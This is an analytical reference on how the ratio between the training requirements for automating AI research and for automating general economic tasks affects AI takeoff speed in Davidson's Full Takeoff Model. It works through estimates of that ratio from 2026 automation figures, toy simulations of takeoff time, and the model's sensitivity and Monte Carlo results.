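In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research jobs are much harder to automate than they look. They say that even AI research requires people to work independently on a computer, plan over long periods and exercise "research taste", the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing. They expect AI to acquire these abilities more slowly than abstract reasoning. They think that by the time AI can do much of the research, it will already have taken over many other remote jobs. This view implies a k near or below 1.

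Other parts of their case are irrelevant to k. They point to the physical work in biology laboratories, but the research pool excludes biology, and the FTM treats physical work as equipment anyway. They also estimate that research has contributed only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. This estimate concerns how much automated research would be worth to the economy, and AI research could still be ten times easier to automate than other work.

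Slow feedback is a better argument for a low k, and Davidson's reasoning about task length gives a rough estimate of its effect. If AI has to learn typical office work from one-hour stretches and typical research from eight-hour stretches, research needs eight times as much training compute, which on its own would make k one eighth. Automatic checking helps only partly, because checking a research idea might require a training run that lasts for weeks. Davidson gave the task-length argument little weight when he estimated the gap, and it deserves no more weight here.

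The general economy also contains a great deal of simple work, which affects k because k compares the easiest 20% of each pool, whatever those tasks are. Suppose a fifth of all pay is for work such as transcription, checking invoices and answering routine questions, but only a tenth of research pay is for work that simple. An AI that can do only this work can do 20% of the general economy's work and 10% of research. On the FTM's curve with a 4-OOM gap, that implies a k of about one seventh.

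At the other end of the curve, k can't fall below 1 if the general economy includes AI researchers' jobs, because an AI that does every paid task also does AI research. But AI researchers earn a tiny fraction of the world's pay, so AI could in principle do 99% of general-economy tasks and still be poor at research.

The arguments for and against a k above 1 are mostly about different tasks. Simple office work lowers k for the first few percent of tasks, checkable programming raises it after that, and research taste and long projects bring it back towards 1 for the last tasks. A single value for k is therefore an average over the part of the curve the modeller cares about most. For the early acceleration of research, the case for a k above 1 looks stronger, because programming makes up so much of the work.

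### Training requirements and deployment delays

Some popular reasons for expecting early automation of research don't belong in k. Davidson's definition of "readily", with its one-year limit on changes to workflows, is enough to decide whether a reason belongs in most cases.

An AI might fit into a research laboratory after three months of work but need three years of reorganisation in a hospital. It can readily do the laboratory's tasks but not the hospital's. A more capable AI, which could cope with messy records and incomplete instructions, might need only a year in the hospital. Slow integration therefore gives the hospital's tasks a higher training requirement, which raises k. By contrast, a law that requires a doctor's signature delays the use of AI without changing what AI can do, and no amount of extra training removes it.

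| Reason to expect early automation of research | Where it belongs in the model |
|---|---|
| Computers can check code and benchmark results | Training requirement |
| Companies have the data and train for research | Training requirement |
| Research tolerates unreliable ideas | Training requirement, if tests are cheap |
| Laboratories can adapt their workflows within a year | Training requirement, through "readily" |
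| Research faces fewer regulations | Deployment delay |
| Research has no customers who distrust AI | Deployment delay |
| High salaries justify expensive AI | Cost of running the AI |
| Research involves little physical work | Share of tasks done by equipment |

The point about salaries comes from the reply to Epoch AI. If the first AI workers are expensive to run, companies will first use them to replace the best-paid people. An AI that costs $50 an hour saves money if it replaces a researcher on $300 an hour, but loses money if it replaces a clerk on $20. The training run that produced the AI is the same size in both cases.

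Davidson expects only short deployment delays in AI research and chip production, because neither deals directly with the public. The FTM leaves out deployment delays in both pools. He accounts for them afterwards by lengthening the model's takeoff estimate by about 30%, which also covers work the model omits, such as gathering data.

No constant value of k can represent a fixed delay in the general economy, because growth in effective compute speeds up during takeoff and k would have to keep rising to match. Suppose regulation holds back AI in the general economy by two years. If effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, it grows by a factor of 10 over those two years. At 1 OOM a year the factor is 100, and at 3 OOMs a year it is a million.

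*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* raises a similar objection to Davidson's use of a smaller gap to represent slow integration. In the most extreme scenarios, software improves at an ever-increasing rate, which requires the delay between inventing an algorithm and using it to shrink towards zero. Any fixed minimum delay would prevent this runaway growth, so even a short delay in research deserves its own parameter. A three-month delay hardly matters while software efficiency doubles once a year, but it would matter a great deal if efficiency could otherwise double every month.

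### Reading k off current automation

Observations can replace some of this guesswork. The modeller estimates what share of each pool an AI system could readily automate at one date, then finds both shares on the general-economy curve. Suppose AI can do 5% of general-economy tasks and 20% of research tasks. On the FTM's curve, raising the general-economy share from 5% to 20% would take a training run about 27 times larger, so k is about 27.

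To write this as a formula, let p(s) be the number of OOMs from the requirement for 20% of general-economy tasks to the requirement for a share s of them. It is negative for shares below 20%. Then

log₁₀(k) = p(research share) − p(general-economy share)

With a 4-OOM gap, the curve in the simulation's code gives these values:

| Share of tasks | p, in OOMs |
|---|---|
| 1% | −1.89 |
| 2% | −1.77 |
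| 5% | −1.43 |
| 10% | −0.86 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.71 |
| 100% | 4 |

In the example, log₁₀(k) is 0 − (−1.43) = 1.43, so k is about 27. The simulation's random runs allow present-day automation of at most 5% for research and 1% for the general economy. Those shares would give a k of about 3.

The compute requirement for AGI cancels out, so the modeller doesn't need to know whether AGI takes 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ FLOP. But every value of p is proportional to the gap, so halving the gap replaces k with its square root, which reduces k from 27 to about 5.

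Both shares have to be measured for the same AI. A company's research agents may run on a model that hasn't been released, while figures for the wider economy reflect products already on sale. If the internal model is six months ahead of those products and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate John Crox reported in 2025, the internal model has about 3.3 times as much effective compute. The modeller then has to divide the estimate of k by 3.3, or by more if effective compute is growing faster.

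The standard of judgement also has to be the same for both pools. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests measuring automation by listing the tasks people do, noting what they earn for each, and asking whether AI could take it over with limited engineering. Davidson admits that this would involve many arbitrary judgement calls. These distort the comparison less if the same people judge both pools. If a lenient assessor judges research and a strict one judges the rest of the economy, k will come out high even if the tasks are equally hard.

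### What the 2026 figures measure

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the internal research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Entering 46% as the research share would be a mistake, because the figure covers only tasks of a certain length that staff chose to hand over. It also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If AI always succeeds at 46% of the kinds of task and always fails at the others, it has automated 46% of them. But if it succeeds at every kind 46% of the time, unpredictably, someone has to check every result and redo more than half of them, and AI might not have automated any kind of task completely. The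 rates of 79% and 25% show that success depends on the kind of task, but even at 79%, about one attempt in five fails.

The rise since March is another reason for caution. On the FTM's curve with a 4-OOM gap, going from 23% to 46% of research tasks automated takes about 20 times as much effective compute, but at Crox's rate, compute grows only about fourfold in seven months. Compute may have grown much faster in 2026, or the gap may be closer to 2 OOMs. A third explanation is that success on tasks of one length rises faster than the share of all tasks automated. This very likely accounts for at least part of the discrepancy, since success on four-hour tasks can approach 100% while AI still fails at month-long projects.

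The share of code that AI writes can be even more misleading. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so at most about 12% were fully automated. Programming is only part of research, so the automated share of the whole research pool could be higher or lower.

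For the general economy, the most common statistic is the share of businesses that use AI. This counts a firm that drafts one letter a week with a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated its whole call centre, so it can far exceed the share of tasks automated. It can also fall short of what AI could readily automate, because many firms haven't tried tools that would already be profitable for them. Counting occupations is no better, because the result depends on how much of an occupation must be automatable for it to count. Davidson cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks machine learning could do, but few are fully automatable. A survey could put automation near 100% if it counted the first group, or near zero if it counted only the second.

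### A worked estimate

The OpenAI figures can still give a rough research share if the modeller adds some assumptions. Suppose that pieces of work lasting up to four hours make up half of paid research time, that AI does 46% of them, and that it can't yet do anything longer. The research share is then 0.5 × 0.46, or 23%. If only half of the successes are in kinds of work that AI does reliably enough to be left alone, the share falls to about 12%. If short pieces of work make up 80% of research time and all the successes count, it rises to 37%. For the general economy, assume 2%, 5% or 10%. These three numbers are guesses, and the proportions of research time are too. With a 4-OOM gap, the values of k are:

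| General-economy share | Research share 12% | Research share 23% | Research share 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 11 | 67 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 40 | 250 |
| 2% | 12 | 88 | 550 |

The estimates run from 1.5 to 550, even though none of the assumptions is absurd. Changing the gap widens the range further. The middle value of 40 becomes about 6 with a gap of 2 OOMs and about 250 with a gap of 6 OOMs.

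The shape of the curve below 20% matters nearly as much. Davidson suspects this part should be at least twice as long as it is in the FTM. Doubling its length squares any k that comes from two shares below 20%. With shares of 12% for research and 5% for the general economy, k rises from 5.5 to about 30.

Google DeepMind's experience helps narrow the range. Under the 1/(1 − x) rule, which ignores the computing power needed for experiments, automation multiplies research output by at least 1.14 for a share of 12%, 1.3 for 23% and 1.6 for 37%. The company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A 60% increase in research output would be much harder to miss in such an index than a 14% increase, which could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI may be further along, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could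 hide some of the effect. Even so, the evidence favours the 12% column, which also matches the share of code changes that needed no human contribution.

In that column, k runs from 1.5 to 12, and 5 is a sensible middle value for a 4-OOM gap. The forecast is also worth running with k = 1 and k = 30. A value near 1 would be right if OpenAI's agents ran on models well ahead of those in general use, since a six-month lead cuts 5.5 to 1.7. A value of 30 would be right if the lower part of the curve is as long as Davidson suspects. A modeller who prefers a different gap should repeat the calculation rather than reuse 5.

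Better data on research would narrow the estimate more than better data on the general economy. k varies by a factor of about 45 across the three research shares when the general-economy share is fixed at 5%, but only by a factor of 8 across the three general-economy shares when the research share is fixed at 12%. An AI company could help most by publishing a list of the kinds of research work its staff now leave to AI without checking, along with the share of research pay that used to go to each.

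## Tracing how easier research changes takeoff speed

A higher k speeds up takeoff because a training run of a given size automates more AI research, and the extra research lets the next run use more effective compute and automate even more research. Automation of the general economy also speeds up, because the same training runs automate both pools of tasks.

### One cycle of the research loop

Suppose k is 10, the effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs, and both requirement curves are the straight lines from the earlier example. The largest training run then grows by half an OOM, or about threefold, from 10^32 to 10^32.5 effective FLOP.

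1. AI can now do 50% of research tasks, up from 40%. In the general economy it goes from 20% to 30%.
2. Researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do. By the 1/(1 − f) rule, where f is the automated share, research input rises from 1.67 to 2 times what people alone would supply, an increase of 20%.
3. Software and chips improve faster. If cumulative software research was growing at 25% a year, it now grows at 30%, and with returns of 1.25 the growth of software efficiency rises from 31% to 37.5%. Equipment does 30% of hardware research, so the same automation raises input there by only 14%, and growth in FLOP per dollar goes from about 31% to 35%.
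4. Effective compute grows faster. With spending growth of 22%, the total rises from about 84% to 95% a year, or from 0.37 to 0.41 OOM. The next half OOM takes 14.6 months instead of 16.4.

Two months is a small gain, but each cycle is stronger than the last. Going from 50% to 60% automation raises research input by 25%, and going from 80% to 90% doubles it. A higher k speeds up takeoff by putting research at a higher level of automation, where the same increase in automation adds more input. With a k of 1, the same training run would have taken research automation from 20% to 30%, which raises input by only 14%.

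Better software and chips also let people run more AI workers on tasks AI already does. This second effect doesn't depend directly on k. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI workers in software research get about 10% of the world's computing power soon after wake-up.

Other technologies also have this kind of feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. But people still do much of the work in chip design, which limits the speedup from better tools. As AI does more of the work in AI research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of that research.

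### The weaker loop through the economy

Automating general-economy tasks raises effective compute only by increasing spending on chips. In the FTM, the growth rate of that spending rises by as much as the growth rate of the whole economy. In Davidson's example, world growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, which adds 4 percentage points to the growth of spending on training runs. Even this unprecedented boom would add less than 0.02 OOM a year to effective compute.

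In the example above, AI's share of general-economy tasks rises from 20% to 30%. This raises cognitive output by 14%, but equipment accounts for half of production, so total output rises by only about 7%. If spending on chips also rises by 7%, effective compute gets a one-time increase of 0.03 OOM. The faster research adds about 0.045 OOM in the first year and more in later years.

The economic loop gets stronger as AI automates more of the economy. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI that has automated 60% of general-economy tasks would add about 30 percentage points to world growth if effective compute were doubling or tripling every year. Chip spending would then be growing fast enough to matter. But by that stage, if k is 10, AI has also automated 80% of research tasks, so research input is already at least five times what people alone could supply.

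### How much automation multiplies research

The 1/(1 − f) rule gives the minimum, which applies when AI does just as much work on each automated task as people do on each of the others. For larger amounts of AI labour, the standard formula from growth economics is

research input = [(1 − f) × (L ÷ (1 − f))^ρ + f × (C ÷ f)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is human labour and C is AI labour, measured as the number of people who could do the same work. People spread evenly over the tasks AI can't do, which gives L ÷ (1 − f) per task, and AI workers spread over the rest. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how strong the bottleneck is. When ρ is just below zero, extra work on one task largely makes up for a shortage on another, but when it is very negative, the scarcest task determines output.

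If C grows without limit and ρ is negative, the second term vanishes and research input reaches a ceiling:

maximum multiplier = (1 ÷ (1 − f))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The table gives the multiplier for different amounts of AI labour.

| Share of research automated | AI matches human work per task | AI does 10 times as much per task | AI does 100 times as much | Unlimited AI |
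|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.8 | 15.6 |

On the straight-line curves with a 4-OOM gap, these three shares are also how much of research AI has automated when it has automated 20% of the general economy, for a k of 1, 10 and 100 respectively. At that point, raising k from 1 to 10 makes research at least a third faster, and up to 2.4 times as fast if AI labour is plentiful. Raising k from 1 to 100 makes research between 2 and 8 times as fast.

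The upper figures are much less certain than the lower ones because they depend heavily on ρ. If ρ were −1, the exponent would be 2, and unlimited AI at 60% automation would multiply research by 6 instead of 16. A forecaster who thinks a few human decisions delay all the other work in a laboratory should choose a more negative ρ, which makes k matter less.

### What holds research back

These multipliers apply to the amount of research people and AI do in a year, not to the speed of progress. The same boost to research speeds up progress less over time, because discoveries get harder to make. Suppose annual and cumulative software research are both growing at 20% a year, and automation suddenly doubles the annual amount. Software progress is at first twice as fast as it would have been, but only 1.7 times as fast after one year, 1.4 times after three years, and 1.2 times after five. In the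 long run, software efficiency stays 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as high as it would have been.

A single burst of automation therefore raises effective compute by a fixed amount, here about 0.4 OOM. For progress to stay fast, AI has to keep automating more tasks, or the number of AI workers has to keep growing. Davidson accepts that multipliers like those in the table are roughly right if AI crosses the gap quickly but may be far too high if the gap is wide. The FTM corrects for this by tracking cumulative research.

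Another limit is the computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can't, the feedback loop dies out no matter how many AI researchers there are. But researchers might be able to run fewer experiments by designing them better and choosing them more carefully.

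In an invented example, experiments make up 30% of software research, a ρ of −0.5 also applies between experiments and thinking, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Ten times as much thinking then produces 3.7 times as much research, and unlimited thinking produces 11 times as much. Fixed computing power for experiments also reduces the benefit of a higher k. At the start of general-economy takeoff, a k of 10 makes research 21% faster than a k of 1, compared with 33% faster without this limit.

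The wait for factories to make new chips weakens the hardware loop considerably. If the world adds a third to its stock of AI chips each year and designers double the performance of new chips, total computing power a year later is 25% higher than it would have been otherwise. Doubling software efficiency doubles effective compute immediately. If k is high because AI is good at programming and mathematics, rather than at hardware research, most of k's effect comes through the faster software loop.

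The best recent estimate of the loop's overall strength comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. For that to happen, a 1% improvement in algorithms must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. To meet the condition, they calculate, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising.

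Research automation can shorten takeoff well before the loop reaches that threshold. As long as people keep adding researchers and chips, AI only has to add to the growth these inputs produce. But the estimate is evidence against very short takeoffs in which research accelerates without rising investment, at least at 2026 levels of automation.

### A toy simulation

Davidson found that a very simple model reproduces the FTM's main result. The model is a journey of length 1 in which the speed is 1 ÷ x when the distance left is x, so the speed doubles by the halfway point. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of his summary, the last part of the journey, of length d, takes d seconds at a constant speed of 1 and d²/2 seconds with the acceleration, which is 2/d times faster. Takeoff from 20% to 100% is the last 0.8 of the journey, so automation makes it 2.5 times faster, about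 the same as in the FTM. The close match is partly luck, because the simple model ignores both diminishing returns, which makes it too fast, and the extra output from AI workers who outnumber people, which makes it too slow.

His version has only one pool. The toy simulation below is original to this reference, and adds a second pool using these assumptions:

- The gap is 4 OOMs, and both requirement curves are straight lines.
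- Without automation, effective compute grows at 0.5 OOM a year, so takeoff would last 8 years.
- Research automation multiplies this speed by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks AI can do.
- The multiplier can't exceed 10, which it reaches when f is 90%. Without a cap, speed would become infinite once AI could do all research.

For a k of 10, let x be the number of OOMs above the 10³² FLOP at which AI can do 20% of general-economy tasks. The research share is 0.4 + 0.2x, so the speed is 0.5 ÷ (0.6 − 0.2x) OOMs a year. Turning this upside down gives the time each OOM takes:

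years per OOM = (0.6 − 0.2x) ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 − 0.4x

This falls steadily from 1.2 years at the start to 0.2 years when x is 2.5 and research reaches 90%. Integrating from 0 to 2.5 gives

1.2 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.75 years

The remaining 1.5 OOMs go by at the maximum speed of 5 OOMs a year, which takes 0.3 years. Takeoff in the general economy therefore lasts 2.05 years. The same calculation for other values of k gives:

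| k | Research share when the general economy is at 20% | Speed at that point, OOMs a year | General-economy takeoff | Research takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.63 | 3.25 years | 3.25 years |
| 3 | 30% | 0.71 | 2.6 years | 3.25 years |
| 10 | 40% | 0.83 | 2.05 years | 3.25 years |
| 100 | 60% | 1.25 | 1.25 years | 3.25 years |

A k of 10 shortens general-economy takeoff by 37% at any starting speed, but the number of years takeoff lasts depends on that speed. If effective compute grew at 1 OOM a year without automation, close to the rate John Crox reported in 2025, all the times in the table would halve, and takeoff with a k of 10 would last about a year.

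The toy model exaggerates the acceleration in several ways. For example, it speeds up everything, including growth in spending on training runs, which research automation barely affects. In Davidson's eight-year calculation, spending accounted for roughly 0.2 of the 0.5 OOM a year. If only the other 0.3 speeds up, general-economy takeoff lasts 4.0 years with a k of 1 and 2.8 years with a k of 10. Raising k from 1 to 10 then shortens takeoff by 32% instead of 37%, so this correction changes the length of takeoff more than the effect of k.

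The toy model also leaves out diminishing returns. Automating half of research permanently doubles its speed in the toy model, whereas in the FTM most of that gain would wear off within five years unless automation kept rising. For a high k, takeoff in the toy model is short enough that this may not change the times much, but it matters more for a k of 1, where takeoff lasts longest.

The maximum multiplier of 10 is arbitrary. With a maximum of 5, takeoff takes 3.4, 2.4 and 1.8 years when k is 1, 10 and 100. The maximum hardly changes the result when k is 1, because research is nearly fully automated for only a short time before takeoff ends. When k is 100, AI can do all research by the middle of the general economy's gap, and the rest of takeoff depends entirely on how fast fully automated research can go.

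In the toy model, a better AI also starts speeding up research as soon as its abilities improve. In reality, a company has to train and deploy it first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the generation time. Ord proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, even if each generation brings larger improvements.

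A delay only modestly lengthens takeoff as Davidson defines it. If a new AI replaces the old one every four months and research speed stays constant in between, general-economy takeoff lasts 3.55 years with a k of 1, 2.3 years with a k of 10 and 1.45 years with a k of 100. The delay adds 9% in the first case and 16% in the last, because a fixed wait is a larger share of a shorter takeoff. At the toy model's maximum speed, effective compute would grow almost 50-fold between one AI and the next, so a smooth curve describes that period poorly.

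The most doubtful assumption may be that progress in research carries over fully to the rest of the economy. In both the FTM and the toy model, every OOM of effective compute moves both pools along their curves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as improving the score on an AI research benchmark, from the "broad" abilities that most paid work requires. AI might get much better at narrow abilities without getting much better at broad ones. If automated research mostly discovers ways to train better programmers, general-economy takeoff will take longer than any of these figures suggest, and a constant k can't represent the growing distance between the pools.

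### Why the two pools' takeoff times diverge

Making research easier to automate doesn't shorten research takeoff. Whatever k is, AI still has to cross 4 OOMs to get from 20% to 100% of research tasks. Its speed at each point depends on the share of research it has already automated, so it also goes through the same sequence of speeds.

The general economy has its own 4 OOMs to cross, but it starts and finishes later. With a k of 10, it starts 1 OOM after research does. That first OOM, in which research goes from 20% to 40% automation, is the slowest part of research takeoff and lasts 1.4 years. None of this time counts towards general-economy takeoff. In exchange, the general economy has 1 OOM left when AI can do all research, and crosses it at top speed in 0.2 years:

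3.25 − 1.4 + 0.2 = 2.05 years

With a k of 100, the general economy avoids 2.4 slow years and adds 0.4 fast ones. Much of the acceleration happens before general-economy takeoff begins, so a forecaster who looks only at the length of that takeoff would miss it.

Davidson gives the same explanation for his random runs, in which research takeoff is longer than general-economy takeoff. The dates fit it well. In the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the simulation's website, the median date for automating 20% of research tasks is 2036.7, against 2038.3 for the general economy. For 100%, the medians are 2042.9 and 2043.3. Research leads by 1.6 years at the start and by less than five months at the end. (These dates use Davidson's 2023 parameters, so the differences between them are more informative than the years themselves.)

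Research takeoff doesn't stay exactly constant in the FTM, because its speed depends on investment as well as automation. Investment rises sharply after wake-up, at 6% of general-economy tasks. With a 4-OOM gap and a k above about 20, AI reaches 20% of research tasks before wake-up, while investment is still growing slowly. Making research easier could then lengthen research takeoff, even though AI can do all research sooner.

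### Takeoff time and the date of AGI

Takeoff can get shorter without AGI arriving sooner. To show both effects, the toy model measures time from when the largest training run reaches 10³⁰ effective FLOP. The table uses the FTM's curve for shares below 20%, where the straight line works badly.

| k | 20% of research | 20% of general economy | 100% of research | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.63 years | 3.63 years | 6.88 years | 6.88 years |
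| 3 | 2.69 years | 3.41 years | 5.94 years | 6.04 years |
| 10 | 1.72 years | 3.12 years | 4.97 years | 5.17 years |
| 100 | 0 years | 2.40 years | 3.25 years | 3.65 years |

Raising k from 1 to 10 brings AGI forward by 1.7 years. Of that, 1.2 years comes from a shorter general-economy takeoff and half a year from that takeoff starting earlier. For comparison, Davidson estimates that all the help from AI systems short of AGI, in research and in the wider economy, brings AGI forward by about 6 years relative to Bio Anchors.

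But this depends on which pool's requirements the modeller keeps fixed. The table keeps the general-economy thresholds at 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP and lowers the research thresholds. A modeller who has based the research thresholds on evidence from AI companies would instead keep those fixed and raise the general ones. With research at 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP, a k of 10 puts AGI at 10³⁷ FLOP. The date when AI can do all research is then the same as with a k of 1, but AGI arrives 0.2 years later.

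General-economy takeoff lasts 2.05 years in both versions, because its length depends only on the distance between the curves. Two forecasters could therefore agree that a higher k means a faster takeoff but disagree about whether it brings AGI closer. A forecaster who raises k because AI did unexpectedly well at research should expect AGI sooner, while one who raises it because AI did unexpectedly badly at office work should expect AGI slightly later.

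### Frictions outside research

The 1/(1 − f) rule relies on people moving straight to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. This is unrealistic for much of the economy. If AI automated the whole trucking industry, drivers might need years to find and learn other work, and output would rise by less than the rule predicts in the meantime.

In reply to a reader who raised this problem, Davidson agreed that such delays would slow takeoff but expected the effect to be small. He argued that most of what drives takeoff in AI capabilities happens within AI research, and that AI is unlikely to automate a particular research job completely. Instead, he argued, it will take over parts of many jobs, leaving researchers to spend more time on the other parts.

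His argument fits the difference in strength between the two loops. If truck drivers take years to retrain, the world has somewhat less money for chips, but AI companies can still automate their own research. In the toy model, such delays don't change takeoff speed because the wider economy has no influence on it.

By the same reasoning, frictions inside research matter more. If AI takes over 40% of research tasks but researchers use only half of the freed time well, work on each remaining task rises by a third instead of two thirds. This could easily happen if AI takes over programming and the remaining work is in chip laboratories, where programmers would be of little help.

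## Measuring how much takeoff speed depends on the ratio

With k somewhere between 1 and 30, a modeller needs to know how much the forecast changes across that range. One way to find out is to vary k and leave every other parameter at its best guess, which shows the effect of k in a single scenario. Another is a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws all the parameters at random thousands of times to show how widely forecasts vary when everything is uncertain at once. Davidson did both with the FTM. Easier research mattered, though less than several other parameters, and neither test isolates its effect cleanly.

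### Changing one parameter at a time

Davidson gave each parameter a conservative value that slows takeoff, a best guess, and an aggressive value that speeds it up. According to the instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation's public code, the program runs each parameter at all three values while the others stay at their best guesses. It then ranks the parameters by the difference in takeoff length between the conservative and aggressive values.

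Davidson concluded that these parameters matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

1. the AGI training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for parallel research
4. the returns to software research
5. the requirement ratio, k
6. how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can make up for less training

The penalty for parallel research allows for the effort people waste when many of them work on the same problems at once.

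The AGI training requirement comes first partly because it limits the size of the gap. It also determines how much companies can still expand their training runs when takeoff begins. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share of the world's computing power used in the largest training run could rise by 3 to 4 OOMs, but that by 2030 only 1 to 2 OOMs of that increase would still be possible. If AGI is easy to train, takeoff starts while most of the increase is still possible, and companies can cross much of a narrow gap just by moving more chips into one run.

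Davidson's summary ranks the parameters without giving the size of their effects in years, so fifth place could mean a change of several years or a few months. The code has a command that compares a single parameter's three values in detail, so a modeller can get the figure for k directly.

Epoch AI calls the published test a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Its ranking calls for caution partly because it uses a definition of takeoff length that the code's instructions describe as complex. Anyone interested in k would do better to rerun the test with a simpler measure, such as years from 20% to 100% of general-economy tasks.

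"Aggressive" also refers only to takeoff speed. A narrow gap is aggressive because AI crosses it quickly. But if the AGI requirement stays the same, a narrower gap makes the 20% mark harder to reach, which delays AGI. A ranking by effect on the date of AGI could be quite different.

### Drawing all the parameters at random

Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis runs the simulation 10,000 times. In half of the draws, a parameter falls between its conservative value and its best guess, and in the other half between its best guess and its aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are log-uniform, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. The only exception is the AGI training requirement, which is drawn from the Bio Anchors distribution, shifted up by one order of magnitude.

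Suppose a modeller gives k a conservative value of 1, a best guess of 5 and an aggressive value of 30. Half of the runs have k below 5, and a quarter have k above 12, the geometric midpoint of 5 and 30. If the modeller raises the aggressive value to 100, a quarter of the runs have k above 22. Many more runs then start takeoff with research well ahead, even though the best guess is still 5.

According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary, every draw falls between the conservative and aggressive values. In the code's instructions, those values are instead the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a tenth of the draws fall outside the range. It is worth checking which rule a copy of the code follows before comparing its results with Davidson's.

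Davidson also correlated some of the parameters. Growth rates of investment in different parts of AI, such as software research and hardware research, are strongly correlated. The AGI requirement and the gap are moderately correlated, because a very high requirement makes it more likely that AI can do the easiest fifth of tasks with far less compute. Low AGI requirements are moderately correlated with fast growth in investment, because investment can grow faster from a smaller base. He thinks he made these correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extremes, although the limits on each parameter's range have the opposite effect.

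None of the three correlations he considers most important involves k, but there is a case for adding one that does. If AI needs long stretches of experience to learn difficult work, that could make AGI harder to train and research harder relative to office work. A high AGI requirement would then go with a low k.

### Results for the two pools

The table gives takeoff times in years. The runs with lower AGI requirements use a distribution with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The last two rows are Davidson's personal probabilities. He adjusted them by eye for things the model omits and said they were still changing a lot.

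| Estimate | Pool | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main random runs | General economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Main random runs | AI research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Lower AGI requirements | General economy | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower AGI requirements | AI research | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Davidson's own view | General economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view | AI research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

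The simulation's percentiles exclude the runs that don't reach full automation by 2100, about 11% of the main set. These are mostly runs in which AGI is very hard to train, and such runs tend to have slow takeoffs, so the true 90th percentiles are probably higher.

Research takeoff is longer because k lets the general economy skip the slow early part of the acceleration. Lower AGI requirements widen the difference, cutting the median takeoff length by about 40% for the general economy but only 14% for research. This is probably because easier AGI comes with a narrower gap, so the same k covers a larger part of it. At the 10th percentile, research takeoff is slightly longer with the lower requirements. This may be because AI in those runs reaches 20% of research tasks before wake-up, when investment is still growing slowly.

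Davidson's own medians are close to the simulation's because his two main adjustments, neither of which involves k, nearly cancel. He lengthened takeoff by about 30% to account for delays missing from the model, and added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. The added probability is mostly for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He gave about a 6% probability to a jump near the human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Together, the adjustments leave the general-economy median at about 3 years but considerably widen the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

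### The year credited to easier research

Davidson's best-guess scenario has a general-economy takeoff of about 5 years, compared with a median of about 3 years in the random runs. He attributes about one year of the difference to a smaller typical gap (3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4) and the other year to the possibility that research is easier to automate.

If takeoff time is proportional to the gap, the first step shortens takeoff from 5 years to 5 × 3.3 ÷ 4, or 4.1 years. The second step shortens it from 4.1 years to 2.9. In the toy simulation used earlier, with a gap of 3.3 OOMs, that takes roughly a fourfold increase in k, whether k starts at 1 or at 3.

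This shift is surprisingly large, because the sampling rule draws k below the best guess as often as above it. If k were the only uncertain parameter, the median takeoff time would equal the best-guess time. Uncertainty about k can lower the median only when other parameters are uncertain too. Suppose a low k lengthens takeoff by half a year, a high k shortens it by a year and a half, and the two are equally likely. If the other parameters make takeoff time vary by much more than this, the median falls by about half a year, the average of the two effects. For the median to fall by a full year, a high k would have to shorten takeoff by far more than a low k lengthens it. Some of the one-year shift may therefore come from other parameters whose effects are also lopsided.

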